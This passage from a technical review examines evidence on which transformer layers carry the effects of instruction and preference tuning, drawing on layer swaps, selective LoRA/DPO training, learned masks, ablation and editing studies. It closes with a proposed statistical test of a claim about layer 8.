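The effect of a tuned layer can depend on which model computed its input. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this by splitting each model into early and late layers and running all four combinations of base and tuned parts. If Y(early, late) is the score of the tuned model's preferred token minus that of the base model's, the interaction is

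[Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)] − [Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)]

The first bracketed term is the effect of the tuned late layers on the tuned model's state, and the second is their effect on the base model's state. All four runs used the same output stage, which removes one of the ambiguities in Chaudhury's curve.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers raised the score by an average of 2.44 when given input from the tuned model's earlier layers, but by only 0.76 when given input from the base model's. More than two thirds of their effect therefore depended on changes in the earlier layers. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model made from Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers had about the same effect on mathematics prompts with either input, raising the score by 3.28 with the tuned model's and 3.43 with the base model's.

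These averages come from the first token on which the two models disagreed, where the difference is likely to be unusually large. At random later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. It was still positive at every boundary tested from 40% of the depth onwards, so the finding doesn't depend on one choice of split.

Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses, requested either in ordinary language or by made-up codes. The codes increased the dependence on earlier layers by 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the same target behaviour can be divided differently between layers. Testing a claim about layer 8 therefore requires more than one patching direction, because the layer could look important with tuned layers below it and unimportant with base layers below it.

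### Swapping weights and training segments

*Weight Patching* replaces the weights of one attention head or neuron, which separates a change made in that component from one inherited through the residual stream. It finds candidate sources of instruction following in shallow layers, and components that collect and route the signal in middle layers. This is a plausible reason for activation patching to peak in later layers than the changes that matter. However, the method scores a component by how much it restores an internal direction at a chosen layer. For a fixed input, components above that layer can't affect the score, so the search favours lower layers by design.

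Zhao and colleagues swapped larger blocks in a study of OLMo 2 models from 1 to 32 billion parameters and Mistral-7B, comparing base models with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the CKA between base and tuned activations stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 for most of the network but exceeded 12 in the last five layers. In a separate fine-tuning run of the 13-billion-parameter model on another dataset, the change in attention weights, the only weights measured, grew from about 0.05 in early layers to over 0.10 in the last.

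The causal evidence is much weaker. Exchanging the middle layers raised the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 0.003, which would be 42 questions on the full test of about 14,000. Exchanging the layers at either end lowered the score by even less. If the swap changed whether the model was right on 5% of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.002. These results can't establish that the middle layers matter more. Zhao and colleagues report the same overall trend on other tests and models, which offers some support, but they also call the changes marginal.

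They then trained selected fifths of the network with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.375 when they trained one fifth of it and 0.28 when they trained all layers. The paper calls this fifth "upper-middle", but by its own coding it is the second from the bottom.

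With 1,319 test questions, a gap of 0.095 is more than five standard errors, so the choice of questions doesn't explain it. The best segments for the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models beat all-layer training by only 0.03, or about 1.7 standard errors, and Zhao and colleagues picked them after seeing the scores. They also kept the number of trainable parameters nearly constant, so training one fifth of the layers used about five times as many parameters per layer as training all of them, which could account for some of the gain. Comparing segments of equal size avoids the problem, and the segments at either end did worse than the middle ones.

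A finer comparison divided the 13-billion-parameter model into ten segments and tested it on ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. Segments 3 to 6 scored about the same, between 0.469 and 0.477, while the last segment scored 0.382. This is good evidence against training only the end of the network, but it doesn't single out a layer.

### Why "changes most" and "best to train" differ

Selective training freezes most layers, so the remaining ones must produce the whole improvement, whereas measurements of how much each layer changed come from a run in which every layer was trainable. If a change at any of several layers could provide the same correction, ordinary tuning might put most of it in the last layers, even though a middle layer that barely changed in that run could have provided it alone.

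A layer's position also matters, because a small change in a middle layer can alter what many later layers compute, whereas the final layers can only adjust what reaches them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens toward the earlier layers. If so, the last layers could change most because they learn fastest, without being the most useful layers to change.

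"Best to train" doesn't always mean the middle, either. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, ran DPO on only the bottom or top layers of Llama-3.1-8B. On AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, the scores corrected for length were:

| Layers trained with DPO | Score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 3.06 |
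| Top layer | 4.03 |
| Top three layers | 4.05 |
| Bottom layer | 14.94 |
| Bottom three layers | 16.38 |
| All layers | 20.16 |

Zhu and colleagues got about 70% of the gain from full DPO by training only the bottom layer. This shows that training one layer can be enough for most of the gain from preference tuning, even if ordinary tuning produces that gain elsewhere. They didn't test a middle layer in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that the bottom layer is the best one to train.

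### Preference tuning one block at a time

In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) give the most careful evidence on which layers to target in preference tuning. They trained LoRA adapters with DPO on 10,000 pairs from the same Anthropic collection that Chaudhury sampled. They tried eight overlapping windows of layers in each of two models, with three random seeds per window.

The DPO losses are close together, so they are easier to compare by how far each fell from its value before training, which is log 2, or 0.6931. In Qwen2.5-7B, training layers 0–8 lowered the loss only to 0.6919, while training the best window, layers 13–21, lowered it to 0.6753, about fifteen times the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best window was layers 6–16, which reached 0.6559.

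Several windows did about equally well. By the researchers' rule, the good region in Llama included windows covering layers 3 to 19, more than half of its 32 layers. In Qwen it covered layers 9 to 21 out of 28. The loss therefore favors a broad middle region, with no sharp optimum.

To check that this wasn't just an effect of using fewer parameters, Chen and colleagues spread the same number over all layers. The middle block had a lower DPO loss in both models, by 0.0086 in Qwen and 0.0057 in Llama. But both AI judges preferred Llama's responses when the parameters were spread over all layers, so choosing Llama's layers by DPO loss alone would have produced worse responses by their standards.

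They also trained adapters in every layer and then kept only one third of the network's adapters at a time. The table shows how much of the full improvement in loss remained.

| Adapters kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 16% | 50% |
| Middle third | 77% | 65% |
| Last third | 29% | 13% |

The percentages in each column add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The adapters partly substitute for one another. Removing them from Llama's first third also lowered the quality score of its responses by 0.455 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.258 for layers 9–19. The middle layers look most important for the training objective, but not clearly for the behaviour it is supposed to improve.

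### Learned masks and the overlap expected by chance

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, use an algorithm called ILA to choose the layers. ILA first fine-tunes a model, then learns a multiplier for the change in each weight matrix, between 0 (remove the change) and 1 (keep it). It learns the multipliers by lowering the loss on the tuning data. They call each of the 225 matrices a layer, so an ordinary transformer layer contains seven of them.

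For Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, the important sets from three different tuning datasets had Jaccard overlaps between 0.89 and 0.93. This sounds like precise agreement about a few crucial places, but Shi and colleagues defined "important" as the top 75%. Two random sets that each contain a share q of the matrices have an expected overlap of about

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

For q = 0.75 this is 0.60. The overlap can't fall below 0.50, because two sets of that size must share at least half of all the matrices.

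The agreement is still well above chance, which is clearer from the excluded matrices. An overlap of 0.90 between the important sets means the two excluded sets, of about 56 matrices each, share about 47. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.73, compared with 0.14 for random sets. Repeating the analysis on one dataset with different random seeds gave overlaps of 0.91 to 0.92 between the important sets, so changing the dataset made little more difference than changing the seed.

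The sets could overlap heavily without favouring any layer if the algorithm tended to rank one kind of matrix above another throughout the network. A better null model would shuffle the scores across depth separately for each kind of matrix.

Shi and colleagues also tested the ranking by freezing the least important quarter of the matrices. On one dataset, this raised Llama 2-7B's conversation score from 3.98 to 4.15 on a ten-point scale, while freezing two random selections of matrices gave 3.96 and 3.89. The ranking seems useful, although two random selections are few. But training the other 75% of the matrices is almost the opposite of localizing fine-tuning to one layer.

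### Layers that were important before tuning

Ablation can find a layer that matters for a behaviour even if tuning did nothing special to it. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removes layers one at a time from base Qwen and Llama models and from versions given further training. In the Qwen models, mathematical performance fell most around layer 23. The critical layers stayed the same after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. Removing them reduced mathematical accuracy by up to 80% and factual recall by less.

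Layer 23 was already important for mathematical ability in the base model, so tuning didn't create that importance. Someone who ablated only the tuned model might conclude that it did. Tuning could still have improved how the layer works, but ablating both models wouldn't reveal this, because removing the layer removes its old and new functions together.

### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is?

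Researchers often support a localization claim by changing the model at the chosen place and showing that its behaviour changes as expected. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that this doesn't show whether the place was necessary, or the best one to edit. In work on stored facts, it found better places to edit than those identified by localization. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the relationship between localization and editing success varies between models. In one, three localization methods agreed closely, but their scores correlated at only 0.33 with editing success at each depth.

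Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthen the objection by searching for the best possible edit. They tested Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model with 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones and added a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit at 16 random heads did much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference).

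The selected heads' earlier advantage over random heads, which would usually count as strong evidence for them, came from a poor choice of edit. Wang and Veitch replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained on pairs of true and false answers, using a method related to DPO. Edits at the selected heads then worked about as well as training the whole model for truthfulness, but edits at the same random heads were often just as good.

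Wang and Veitch then edited one head at a time. Of 24 random heads, editing five worked as well as full training, and none of the five had activations that separated true from false answers well. If the sample is representative, editing any one of between 70 and 430 of the model's heads would work. They conclude that a successful edit alone provides little or no evidence of location.

There doesn't seem to be a published reply, but the best one would be that a trained edit can add something new to the model. The optimization learned from thousands of examples of true and false answers, and many places in the residual stream could probably carry a newly learned signal to later layers. Installing truthfulness at one location therefore doesn't show that the original model represents it there. The edits were also less local than "one head" suggests. Each edit changed only a single head's 128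 numbers, but its strength depended on all 4,096 numbers that the layer's heads produce.

This reply defends some localization claims, but not the usual argument for them. Copying a tuned model's own activations is less open to the objection than a fitted edit, because the researcher isn't training a new solution at the chosen location. But researchers still need to compare the result with the same intervention at other locations, the kind of comparison that exposed the problem here. Wang and Veitch also note that the selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. These heads may have a special role in scoring given answers, even if they have none in controlling what the model writes.

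### A test of layer 8 against its neighbours

The most direct test of a lasso-selected layer is to swap that layer's weights, alone, and compare the effect with the same swap at the layers next to it. Let M be the average preference margin on a set of response pairs. For each layer ℓ, a researcher would measure

E_ℓ = M(tuned model) − M(tuned model with base layer ℓ)

F_ℓ = M(base model with tuned layer ℓ) − M(base model)

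E_ℓ is what the tuned model loses without the changes to layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what the base model gains from them. Swapping the layer's weights is better than patching the whole residual stream, which also carries over changes from earlier layers. Measuring both E_ℓ and F_ℓ shows whether the effect of the layer's changes depends on the surrounding layers, as it did in Zhou's experiments.

Wang already reset one layer at a time to its base weights in Chaudhury's two Llama models, but measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text. Measuring the preference margin instead would give E_ℓ for all sixteen layers.

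The claim about layer 8 predicts that E_8 and F_8 are clearly larger than the values for layers 7 and 9. The researcher should compute the differences pair by pair, on response pairs that the lasso didn't use. If two layers' effects each have standard deviation s across pairs and a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

s √(2(1 − r)/n)

With 80 pairs, this is 0.16s if the effects are uncorrelated and 0.035s if r is 0.95. Correlation between neighbouring layers' measured effects therefore makes this comparison more precise, although correlation between their shifts makes a regression less precise.

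Two more tests would make the result easier to interpret. Adding random changes of the same size as the tuning changes to each layer's weights would show whether layer 8 is simply more sensitive to any disturbance. Swapping layers 7 to 9 together would show whether they can partly substitute for one another. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the three separate effects, they can, and the single swaps understate what each layer can do.

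Swapping each of the sixteen layers individually, in both directions, requires 32 hybrid models plus the two originals. With two responses in each of 80 pairs, that is 5,440 runs of a model with about a billion parameters, so the study could easily use many more pairs.
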